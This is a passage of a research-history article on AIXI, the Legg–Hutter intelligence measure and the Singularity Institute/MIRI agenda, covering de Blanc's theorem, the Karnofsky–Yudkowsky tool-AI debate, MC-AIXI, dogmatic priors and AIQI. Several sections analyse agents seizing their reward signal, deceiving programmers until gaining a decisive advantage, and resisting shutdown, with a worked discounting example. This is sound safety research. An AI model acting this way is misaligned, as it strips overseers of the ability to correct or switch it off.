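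A larger prize would connect the institute directly to the Legg–Hutter definition, but the evidence for it is weaker. The 2023 version of Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg* says that he received $10,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for his doctoral thesis, and traces the report to the introduction of an email interview on a self-published blog. By 2026, *Shane Legg* stated the prize as fact and omitted the word "Canadian". TIME wrote only that the thesis had won "a notable prize". According to a 2011 copy of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute*, the institute had a Canadian branch with charitable status, founded in 2004. This makes the prize plausible, but these accounts don't include a statement from the branch or from Legg.

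Even if he received it, Legg did not adopt the institute's strategy. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*, he wrote that the institute seemed to him to consider AGI too dangerous to build except through one centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct system. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He would have preferred an organization that funded several promising teams, dropped those that made no progress, and developed general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the organization would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

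Hutter spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, in October 2009. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that his talk, "Foundations of Intelligent Agents", began with Ockham's razor, induction and Turing machines, then turned to what an advanced intelligence would want, including whether it would like drugs, have offspring, kill itself or improve itself. Hutter suggested that one could work out the answers from the mathematics of a reward-maximizing agent. He also said that AIXI sets an upper bound on intelligence, and that this bound might be lower than people expected of the Singularity. The reporter seriously doubted how much such a formalism could reveal.

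Hutter was thus asking some of the institute's questions at its own conference. But he presented them as open, and a limit on intelligence would be a reason to expect less from superintelligent machines. The talk is good evidence that Hutter and the institute were in contact, but not that they agreed.

### De Blanc's theorem

AIXI's rewards have a maximum, but the institute's researchers wanted AI to pursue goals such as human welfare, which need not have one. The clearest technical result from the institute's use of Hutter's framework concerns what happens when that limit is removed. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, wrote it up in association with the institute.

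*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes an agent that exchanges actions and percepts with an unknown environment, much as AIXI does. The agent gives every computable environment a nonzero probability. It applies a utility function to the whole infinite sequence of percepts instead of adding up rewards. The function is unbounded, so for any number, some sequence has a higher utility. De Blanc also required that a computer be able to recognize such sequences from a finite beginning. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

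Expected utility can be finite only if the products it adds up, of utility and probability, shrink towards zero. Each additional bit of program length halves the probability under a Solomonoff-style prior, but a slightly longer program can name an enormously larger number. The lengths in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Program length | Utility of the percepts it produces | Weight | Utility × weight |
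|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 10^10 | about 9 × 10^(−19) | about 0.000000009 |
| 80 bits | 10^100 | about 8 × 10^(−25) | about 8 × 10^75 |
| 100 bits | 10^(10^100) | about 8 × 10^(−31) | still roughly 10^(10^100) |

Between the second row and the third, the weight falls by a factor of about a million, while the utility grows to a number with too many digits to write down. Taking the logarithm of every utility would reduce the third row's to 10^100, but other short programs specify numbers whose logarithms still have too many digits to write down.

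De Blanc had to show that this happens with every utility function and prior of the kind he described. His proof has four steps.

1. For any target number, a program can find a beginning of a percept sequence that guarantees at least that much utility. It cannot simply test the candidates in order, because a test might run forever. So it runs each test for a limited number of steps, then returns with more time, until one succeeds.
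2. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives when it starts from 0 and eventually stops. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function stayed ahead of B, one could write a program that outputs a value of that function plus a constant, and the program would break the record it was supposed to respect.
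3. For each record-holding program, construct an environment that runs it, takes its output as the target, and shows the agent percepts worth at least that much.
4. The probabilities of these environments may shrink quickly, but they stay above a computable lower limit. B outgrows the reciprocal of that limit infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more cannot converge to a finite value. If the utility function also has no lower bound, then by the same argument the sum also has infinitely many terms of −1 or less, and it has no value at all.

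Experience doesn't solve the problem, because de Blanc built his environments to agree with everything the agent has seen so far, so new evidence never lowers their probability. The environments also don't depend on the agent's actions. The expected utility of every plan therefore contains the same infinitely many large terms, and the agent can't choose between plans by comparing infinities. Penalizing long programs more heavily doesn't help either, as long as a computer can calculate some positive lower limit on each probability.

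The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI adds up a finite number of bounded rewards, or to the Legg–Hutter score, because the total reward in any environment is at most 1. It does apply to an AI that values each additional happy life equally, since that AI's utility has no upper limit. Its designers could impose a limit, but further lives would then have to count for less and less as the total approached it. They could also rule out some computable environments in advance, but this would give up the universality that made Hutter's approach attractive.

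De Blanc called another assumption perhaps the most questionable in his paper. His utility function scores percepts, which he compared to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. The same assumption became the main issue when Yudkowsky had to explain AIXI to one of the institute's critics.

### Why AIXI cannot want something outside itself

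Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute in 2012. He argued that developers could build powerful AI as a "tool", which would work out the consequences of possible plans and show them to a person without carrying out any of the plans. In the discussion that followed, he used AIXI to make this idea more exact. He valued AIXI as an unusually precise description on which to test what a tool could and couldn't do, though he did not think it was a promising way to build AI.

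Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's equation could not express what Karnofsky wanted. Hutter's formula scores sense data, and reward is one part of that data. A mathematician can easily replace the reward with some other function of what the agent sees, such as the number of blue dots in a camera picture, but no such function refers to anything beyond the camera. Dai had made much the same objection in 2002, arguing that AIXI's programs can represent the world in any way, so a designer can't know in advance where to find people in their data. Yudkowsky now described this as a deep problem that Hutter had deliberately avoided in his formalism.

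As a first step, Yudkowsky proposed the much smaller problem of specifying an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to produce gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a simple artificial universe, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern that travels diagonally across it. The agent must be free to represent its universe in any way, as AIXI is, but must pursue real gliders rather than the sight of them. He said in 2012 that nobody knew how to do this.

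He also doubted that a powerful tool could simply describe the effects of a plan. Every action has countless effects, so a useful description has to select the ones people care about. Suppose a plan frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A tool with no information about how much people value music might not report the loss. If it reported every changed file instead, the report would be too long for anyone to finish.

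Karnofsky thought that ordinary software already overcame such difficulties. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't think as people do and has limited inputs, but makes good predictions about real roads and shows them in a form that a driver can check. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a brain, and that even the program that won Netflix's film-recommendation competition, a blend of 107 algorithms, was much harder to interpret. He also warned against arguing from whichever past technology seemed most similar, because everyone can choose a different one.

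He wrote that the lesson of his example was "not that everything else works like AIXI", but that people should study an equation much harder before assuming it does what they want. This was a narrower claim than the one he had made for his "acid test" in 2003.

Karnofsky accepted that AGI might differ from ordinary software, but still didn't see why developers would have to prove it safe before running it. He asked for examples of existing programs that developers had failed to make safe by testing and inspection. Another participant suggested cryptography, where designers rely on proofs because a mistake can be catastrophic. Someone replied that proven encryption schemes can still fail, because an attacker can measure the time a real processor takes and the heat it gives off. Such failures are a reason to be cautious about testing, but they equally limit what a proof about an idealized agent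 like AIXI could guarantee.

### What Hutter did and did not concede

In his formal reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky complained that most AI designers described their plans too vaguely for anyone to refute. He called Hutter a rare exception who had specified his agent exactly. Yudkowsky claimed, and Hutter denied, that this exactness had allowed Hutter to realize, after talking with people from the institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

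A reader who knew Hutter slightly found this hard to believe and asked him. "I never said that," Hutter answered. "These are mainly open questions." He referred the reader to his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* for his views on AIXI and the Singularity, and gave permission to correct the record.

The reader published Yudkowsky's response with his permission. He wanted people to see the denial. He said he had noticed that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and need convincing again, and that people commonly forget having held a different opinion. He granted that his own memory might be wrong, but he strongly recalled that Hutter had answered the concern with a variant of AIXI that discounted future rewards extremely steeply. Such an agent would stay in its box and press its reward button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. He proposed that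 he and Hutter start over, without blaming each other, and record a public conversation.

To illustrate the variant, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 every second, and each second's reward counts half as much as the one before. The agent's whole future is then worth 2. If its operators plan to switch it off in a minute, it stands to lose only about 2 × 10^(−18), so it would not give up one second's reward to stop them. If each second's reward instead counted a thousandth less than the one before, the agent would stand to lose about 942 out of 1,000 and would have a strong reason to resist. The steep discount removes that reason, but it also makes the agent useless for any task that takes longer than a few seconds, and the agent might still resist someone who was already reaching for the switch.

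The reader had also questioned Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the institute. Shulman had written that Yudkowsky had earlier argued informally that AIXI would accept a device that fed it perfect rewards, and that this argument had "convinced the AIXI originators". He based this on part of a conversation he had overheard between Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber at a Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber had objected at first and agreed later, although Shulman allowed that the objection might have been a misunderstanding.

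Schmidhuber was a leading researcher at IDSIA when Hutter developed AIXI there, and the university's announcement of Legg's thesis defence lists Schmidhuber as co-advisor with Hutter. He was close to the work, but his agreement doesn't show that Hutter agreed. Yudkowsky first treated Shulman's memory as possible support for his own because the reader had mistakenly told him it concerned Hutter. After the reader corrected the mistake, Yudkowsky's recollection was uncorroborated.

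Hutter's published views fall between the two accounts. In his 2005 book he wrote that an agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers, and that AIXI might hack its reward but would probably resist doing so. He therefore knew of the danger before the 2012 debate, but he had not drawn the conclusion that Yudkowsky attributed to him. If he did propose the steeply discounted variant, that would show he took the concern seriously enough to look for a remedy, but not that he expected AIXI to kill anyone. He may have said more in private than he wrote, but nobody produced a text in which he went further.

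### The research agenda of 2014

By 2014 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its researchers used AIXI to explain which problems they were working on. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six research topics in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that developers of a system smarter than people need to understand exactly what problem it is supposed to solve, and that testing alone cannot give them this understanding.

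Soares and Fallenstein explained the point with chess, as Hutter had. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal player could search the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but the description made clear what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of a generally intelligent agent acting in the real world.

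Soares and Fallenstein called the Legg–Hutter measure "the type of formalization we are looking for". They thought a full description must specify which worlds are possible, how probable each one is, and how to score the agent in each. Solomonoff had answered these questions for a predictor, and Hutter had extended the answers to an agent that acts. Soares and Fallenstein kept the questions but considered the answers too simple.

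They objected that the score counts only what the agent observes. They expected high-scoring agents to find clever ways to seize control of their observations and to neglect the features of the world that the reward was meant to track. Punishing such an agent for trying would teach it to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage, much as in the story Yudkowsky told Goertzel in 2003. This prediction about running a high-scoring agent in the real world goes beyond the formula, because Legg and Hutter's environments are abstract programs in which an agent can earn a high score without any physical channel to seize.

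They therefore proposed scoring the history of the whole environment, which replaces reward with a utility function about the world. Even a concrete goal is then hard to specify. Suppose an agent should produce as much diamond as possible, and its designers define diamond by the arrangement of its carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world uses quantum physics and has no separate atoms, it is unclear what the agent should count as diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called this the problem of ontology identification, and cited work by de Blanc on how an agent should translate its goals when its model of the world changes.

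They shared Legg and Hutter's view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. They wrote that an agent built to optimize its own observations might well become superintelligent but was unlikely to serve human interests. They saw no reason for an artificial agent to acquire a human lust for power or sense of fairness. They relied on a 2012 paper by the institute's Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon for the claim that a superintelligent system could develop its own tools and strategies for control, as people have. Their argument that nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources came from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, not from Hutter.

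Other parts of the agenda concern matters that AIXI's definition leaves out. In the section on decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein returned to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy and asked whether the other player would still count as a copy if it ran the same algorithm in a different programming language, or made the same choice only 98 percent of the time. In the section on logical uncertainty, they considered an agent that knows exactly how a complicated machine works but lacks the time to calculate what it will do. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its unlimited computing power gives it every consequence of every hypothesis at once. They also wanted agents that accept correction from their programmers, which AIXI's equation doesn't provide for.

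### "The perfect rolling sphere"

Yudkowsky (2015) called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory" on a page he wrote for Arbital, an online reference site, and updated in March 2016. He was comparing AIXI to the perfectly round ball on a frictionless slope that physics students learn about before they study real objects. No such ball exists, but someone who can't work out how it would roll won't understand the harder cases. He also described AIXI as a way to build an evil superintelligence using unlimited computing power and a page of Python code.

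He wrote that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that a person or an intergalactic civilization could solve. In 2003 he had told Goertzel that people easily solve some problems that AIXI can't solve at all. The two statements are compatible, since playing against an exact copy of oneself is hardly an ordinary problem. But his emphasis had changed, and the Arbital page presents AIXI mainly as a model of extreme ability and uses its failures as lessons for designers.

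Yudkowsky listed four things that AIXI illustrates: the Cartesian boundary, the seizing of a reward signal, the method of first asking what one would do with unlimited computing power, and the Orthogonality Thesis. The Orthogonality Thesis is the claim that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. AIXI is a simple illustration because the part of its formula that learns and plans stays the same whatever the rewards are for. An operator could reward it for curing diseases or for spreading them, and it would pursue either with equal skill. The formula doesn't show whether practical AI systems separate ability from goals so cleanly.

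Between 2006 and 2016, the institute mostly used AIXI to illustrate its arguments. It had reasons to expect that a capable AI might pursue the wrong goal that did not depend on AIXI. In 2001, before he had thought hard about AIXI, Yudkowsky told the story of an AI that destroys humanity to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. His 2006 case against Hibbard rests on how machines classify pictures. Soares and Fallenstein supported their warning about unexpected shortcuts with a laboratory result from 2002. A program that was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, had turned part of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

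AIXI influenced which questions the institute's researchers chose to study. De Blanc's theorem applies to agents that consider every computable environment, and he named AIXI as an example. Yudkowsky stated his glider problem as a modification of AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein arrived at their first research topic by listing the assumptions that Solomonoff, Hutter and Legg had made and asking how to do without them. One resulting problem, which they called naturalized induction, is to find a counterpart of Solomonoff's method for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

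## Computable versions, intelligence tests, and the choice of programming language

No computer can run AIXI or calculate a Legg–Hutter score. From 2009, researchers replaced the uncomputable parts of both with practical ones, producing a program that learned simple games and a test that ranked a handful of learning programs. Each time, they had to choose a family of hypotheses or a programming language. In 2000, Hutter thought that the choice of reference machine, which sets the programming language, mattered only slightly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this choice can determine whether AIXI does well or fails almost completely.

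### A version of AIXI that runs

AIXI needs unlimited computing power to weigh every program that could be producing its percepts and to search every possible future up to its horizon. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced a workable substitute for each task.

For learning, they used context-tree weighting, an existing method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies which recent bits matter. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last bit is 1. For each context the tree distinguishes, the method counts how often 0 and 1 each came next. It estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s + ½) / (total + 1), so after three 1s and no 0s the estimate is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

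Nobody knows in advance which tree is right, so the method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives simpler trees more weight. A tree that ignores the past has weight 1/2, and one that looks only at the last bit has weight 1/8. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and most of the experiments used a maximum depth of 96. Because the trees share most of their parts, the method can compute the exact average with about one update per level.

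This mixture is far smaller than Solomonoff's. For example, a short program can produce an environment that gives rewards only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. But once the gaps are longer than the maximum depth, a context tree has only zeros and the agent's own actions as context, so it can't predict when the next reward is due. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that their agent would do poorly wherever no context tree of limited depth predicts well, and that it could not handle real images or sound.

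For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them:

1. Starting from the present, follow the futures simulated so far, preferring actions that have earned high average rewards or that few simulations have tried.
2. On reaching a future that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions up to the horizon, drawing each percept from the learned model.
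4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path.

In stage 1, the search rescales each action's average reward to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a bonus of C × √(ln T / Tₐ). T is the number of simulations that have reached the situation, Tₐ is the number that then took the action, and C is a constant. After 100 simulations, an action with 4 trials gets a bonus of 1.07 × C, and one with 96 trials gets 0.22 × C. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions but keeps trying the others. With enough simulations, its choice approaches that of a full search, at least for the model and horizon in use.

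### What it learned to play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. The agent received its percepts as strings of bits and had to learn what they meant. With the experience and search time shown here, it came close to the best possible score on all eight small problems:

| Problem | Average reward per step | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
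|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

In Tiger, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door reported to hide the gold has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two matching reports raise the probability of gold to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7, so listening again is worthwhile. The agent had to discover all this from its percepts.

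As Hutter had expected, the agent learned noughts and crosses much more slowly, needing half a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. A win earned a reward of 2 and took at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move.

In the extended version of Tiger, the agent could listen usefully only while sitting down and had to stand up before opening a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only compared first actions, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The simpler planner did about as well on most of the other problems, which they attributed to how little planning those problems required.

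The Pac-Man test had about 10^60 possible states, and the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning programs on every problem where they could be compared.

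AIXI explores whenever the expected reward from new information exceeds the reward given up to get it. The approximation by Veness and colleagues lost this attractive feature because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most experiments to make up for the reward they gave up. They therefore made it take random actions while it was learning, as ordinary learning programs do.

### Turning the definition into a test

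Legg and Hutter warned that a collection of special-purpose programs might get a respectable IQ score. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe demonstrated this in 2003 with simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. A test based on universal intelligence would draw its problems from a much wider range.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an intelligence test in 2010 that was meant to measure people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials on one scale, without favouring human abilities. The test was "anytime", meaning that an examiner could stop it at any point and still get an estimate. They proposed estimating the score from a random sample of environments in which an agent acting at random would score zero.

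Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used both ideas and stayed closer to the original formula. They chose BF as their reference machine, a tiny programming language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing a number, reading, writing and looping. They generated random BF programs to serve as environments. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so a plain average over the sample already gives short programs more weight.

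At each step, the program read the agent's actions and wrote a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness made several practical changes:

- They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, since no general method can detect endless loops. About 90 percent of programs stayed within the limit.
- They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance.
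- They ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, so its expected score is zero.
- They replaced the limit of 1 on an environment's total reward with trials of a fixed length, because nobody can check whether an arbitrary program respects the limit.

They tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, an agent that acted at random scored zero, as designed. An agent that tracked only the average reward of each action scored higher, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The computable version of AIXI scored highest. It ranked lower in shorter trials because its more complex model took longer to learn. Its score rose steadily with more search time, but extending its context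 trees beyond eight bits of history seemed to add little.

The results agree with what most researchers would have expected, which is some evidence that the formula can rank real programs sensibly. They also stayed roughly the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order of the outputs, but these were small changes to one language. Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and said they had provided only one data point on it.

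In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, compared people with a simple Q-learning program in environments that had three, six or nine states with random connections between them. Legg and Veness reported that people did no better than the program, and suspected that the random patterns suited the program better than they suited people. A test that treats all patterns alike may therefore miss much of what people are good at.

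### A small change of language reverses a ranking

In the earlier three-environment example, the generalist beat the specialist, about 0.259 to 0.25. That result depends on the language used to describe the environments.

Suppose a different language describes the first environment in 1 bit instead of 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The first environment's weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The specialist, which gets the full reward there and nothing elsewhere, now scores 0.5. The generalist scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.05625 + 0.028125, or about 0.434, so the change of language has reversed their ranking.

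Changing the programming language does limited harm to prediction. If every program becomes at most 7 bits longer in the new language, Solomonoff's bound on the total prediction error rises by only 7 × ln 2, or about 5. A predictor eventually sees enough data to correct a bad prior, but an acting agent may never see the data it needs to do so.

### How to make AIXI fail

The easiest way to make AIXI score badly is to weight the test against it. For AIXI with a given reference machine, Leike and Hutter described a version of Hutter's heaven and hell in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. A test can give this environment 99 percent of the weight and share the remaining 1 percent among all computable environments in the usual way. The test still covers every computable environment, but AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent with a different first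 action scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter could also leave the test unchanged and give AIXI a bad prior. They called it the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI obey a fixed policy out of fear. The policy can be any computable one, including doing nothing. The construction works as follows:

1. Start with AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ. Add an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent obeys the policy. The first time the agent disobeys, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever.
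2. Make a new mixture in which this punishing environment has 100/101 of the weight and ξ has 1/101.
3. While the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so no experience can change their shares.
4. Scale the agent's future reward so that 1 is the maximum. Disobeying is worth at most 1/101, or slightly under 0.01, because the punishing environment would pay nothing. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

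Suppose AIXI must predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Following this policy earns an average of 1/3, well above 0.01, so AIXI never tries anything else, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. AIXI is still maximizing expected reward given its prior, and it correctly predicts the results of its own actions. It is wrong only about what would happen if it deviated from the policy, and because it never deviates, it never corrects this error.

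If the dogma is a policy that earns almost as little reward as possible, AIXI with this prior scores close to the minimum on the original Legg–Hutter test. If the test itself uses a dogmatic prior, the policy favoured by that prior scores close to the maximum, so any computable policy can score almost as high as the best possible agent under some choice of reference machine.

Such machines need not be very complicated. Leike and Hutter calculated how many extra bits a program needs to run on the dogmatic machine instead of the ordinary one, and vice versa. With the weights used here, an ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the extra bits describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the weights, and these descriptions can be short if the policy is simple.

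A third construction makes all actions equally good. The machine reads a string of random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the environment sees them. Every action is then equally likely to have any given effect, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one over another. This works only if the agent's lifetime is finite and every program is longer than that lifetime. Leike and Hutter admitted that the length requirement made the machine unnatural.

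### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever machine is chosen, but this does not make it the best agent for any particular world. Hibbard wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts with knowledge of roads would do better on Earth.

Leike and Hutter proved the following year that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. A policy A fails to be Pareto optimal only if some policy B does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. B must then act differently from A after some history. But some environment reproduces that history and afterwards gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as A would, and nothing to any other agent. A does better than B in that environment, so B does not meet the condition. The same argument works for any pair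 of policies, so a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. They regarded AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, although it still has the highest Legg–Hutter score when the test and the agent use the same machine.

### Can a better machine or a different agent solve this?

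Some researchers have hoped to find a natural reference machine that excludes the bad cases. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He sought a stable set of probabilities over machines and proved that none exists. Another proposal is to require the chosen machine and some standard machine to have short translators for each other. Leike and Hutter objected that someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and Leike repeated the objection in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

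Legg and Veness considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and simple physics built in. Problems that are common in reality would then count for more. This could make a useful test, but the designer would be supplying knowledge about our world, so the score would no longer be neutral between possible worlds.

They also suggested that a very powerful agent like AIXI would score well on any machine if it could train on sample environments first. Training should help against the rigged test, since AIXI could learn that its usual first action brings no reward. It would help less with a dogmatic prior, because AIXI will also obey during training if it believes that disobedience there will be punished forever.

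The more successful reply is to make the agent explore more. In 2013 Tor Lattimore described BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. In 2016 Leike, Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved a related result for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again.

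With the dogmatic prior, a Thompson sampler would usually sample the punishing environment and obey. But about once in 101 samples it would draw from the rest of the mixture, and some of those hypotheses would lead it to disobey. If no punishment followed, it would rule out the punishing environment. AIXI acts on the average of all its hypotheses, so the small weight on the rest of the mixture never changes its actions.

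Both results are proven and hold even with a bad choice of machine. But they concern agents other than AIXI, and they compare the agent's reward only with the best reward available from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in hell can still meet the standard. Leike and Hutter also pointed out that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it knows that doing so is probably very harmful or dangerous, so its guarantee depends on taking risks that a sensible agent would avoid.

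### A universal agent that does not model its environment

Until recently, every agent with a proof of this kind predicted what the environment would do. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning the agent learns how good its actions are without learning how the environment works. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) described AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), the first model-free agent proved to behave near-optimally in general environments.

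At each step, AIQI uses a Solomonoff-style mixture to predict the total discounted reward it will receive after each possible action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Unlike AIXI, it does not search through possible futures.

AIQI can't check a prediction until the later rewards have arrived. Kim and Lee therefore insert the actual reward totals into its history at intervals, far enough apart for each total to be known. Suppose each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and AIQI must come within 0.1 of the best achievable value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem then allows settings in which AIQI acts at random once in 10,000 steps, adds up rewards over 917 steps, and inserts a total every 1,307 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long AIQI will take to reach this standard.

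The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its future rewards. But those rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee could meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. AIQI is therefore not a program that someone could simply run. It also falls into traps because it never stops taking random actions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares AIQI with the best policy from its current position.

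AIQI does worse than AIXI when it learns from another agent's records. Suppose that action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and action B leads to two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. If the agent in the records usually picked the door with 0, AIQI will estimate B's value at perhaps 0.2 and take A. An agent that had learned how the doors work would take B and then the door with 1. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail in this way even where AIXI would eventually act optimally.

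### Large sequence predictors as approximations

Context trees were too limited for images, sound or ordinary language, but large neural networks can handle all three. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, considered whether such networks can be seen as approximations of Solomonoff's method.

Developers train a language model by penalizing it for giving a low probability to the symbol that comes next. If the model gave that symbol a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.15 bits. The total penalty is roughly the number of bits the text would take up if the model were used to compress it, so a model that predicts the text better can also compress it more.

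The four-program machine in the first section shows how training could produce Solomonoff's predictions without a list of programs. Suppose we repeatedly choose one of the four programs at random according to its weight, run it, and show the output to a network. Of the outputs that begin with 0101, 9 in 11 continue with a 0, so the network minimizes its penalty by giving 0 a probability of 9/11 after 0101. Solomonoff's method gives the same probability. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this on a larger scale, training networks on data from randomly generated programs for universal machines.

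This is a mathematical fact about a perfect learner with unlimited data of the right kind. Real networks have limited size and training, and their data come mostly from people. A model trained on the internet therefore learns something closer to a mixture of the sources of human text than to a mixture of all programs. Genewein and colleagues described training on such data as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Researchers have measured this improvement on many tasks, but the link to Solomonoff's ideal is an interpretation.

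A predictor alone does not pursue goals. Genewein and colleagues wrote that AIXI's recipe would suggest adding explicit planning, including search before each action. The 2009 agent also combined prediction with planning, but it used context trees for prediction instead of a large network. They left open how close current AI agents, which combine language models with tools and extra reasoning steps, come to this ideal, and whether models trained with rewards learn to plan internally.

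### The argument of "From AGI to ASI"

Genewein and colleagues used universal AI to support an argument about progress beyond the human level. They defined AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large organizations of experts on virtually all tasks. Their rough standard of comparison for ASI was tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They placed AIXI at the top of this scale, as a limit that real systems can approach but never reach.

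They described four ways in which AI might move from AGI to ASI: larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI research. They estimated that effective computing power had been growing about tenfold a year, by multiplying annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. At that rate, it would grow ten-billionfold in ten years. They said each estimate was uncertain, and that shortages of data or other obstacles might slow progress.

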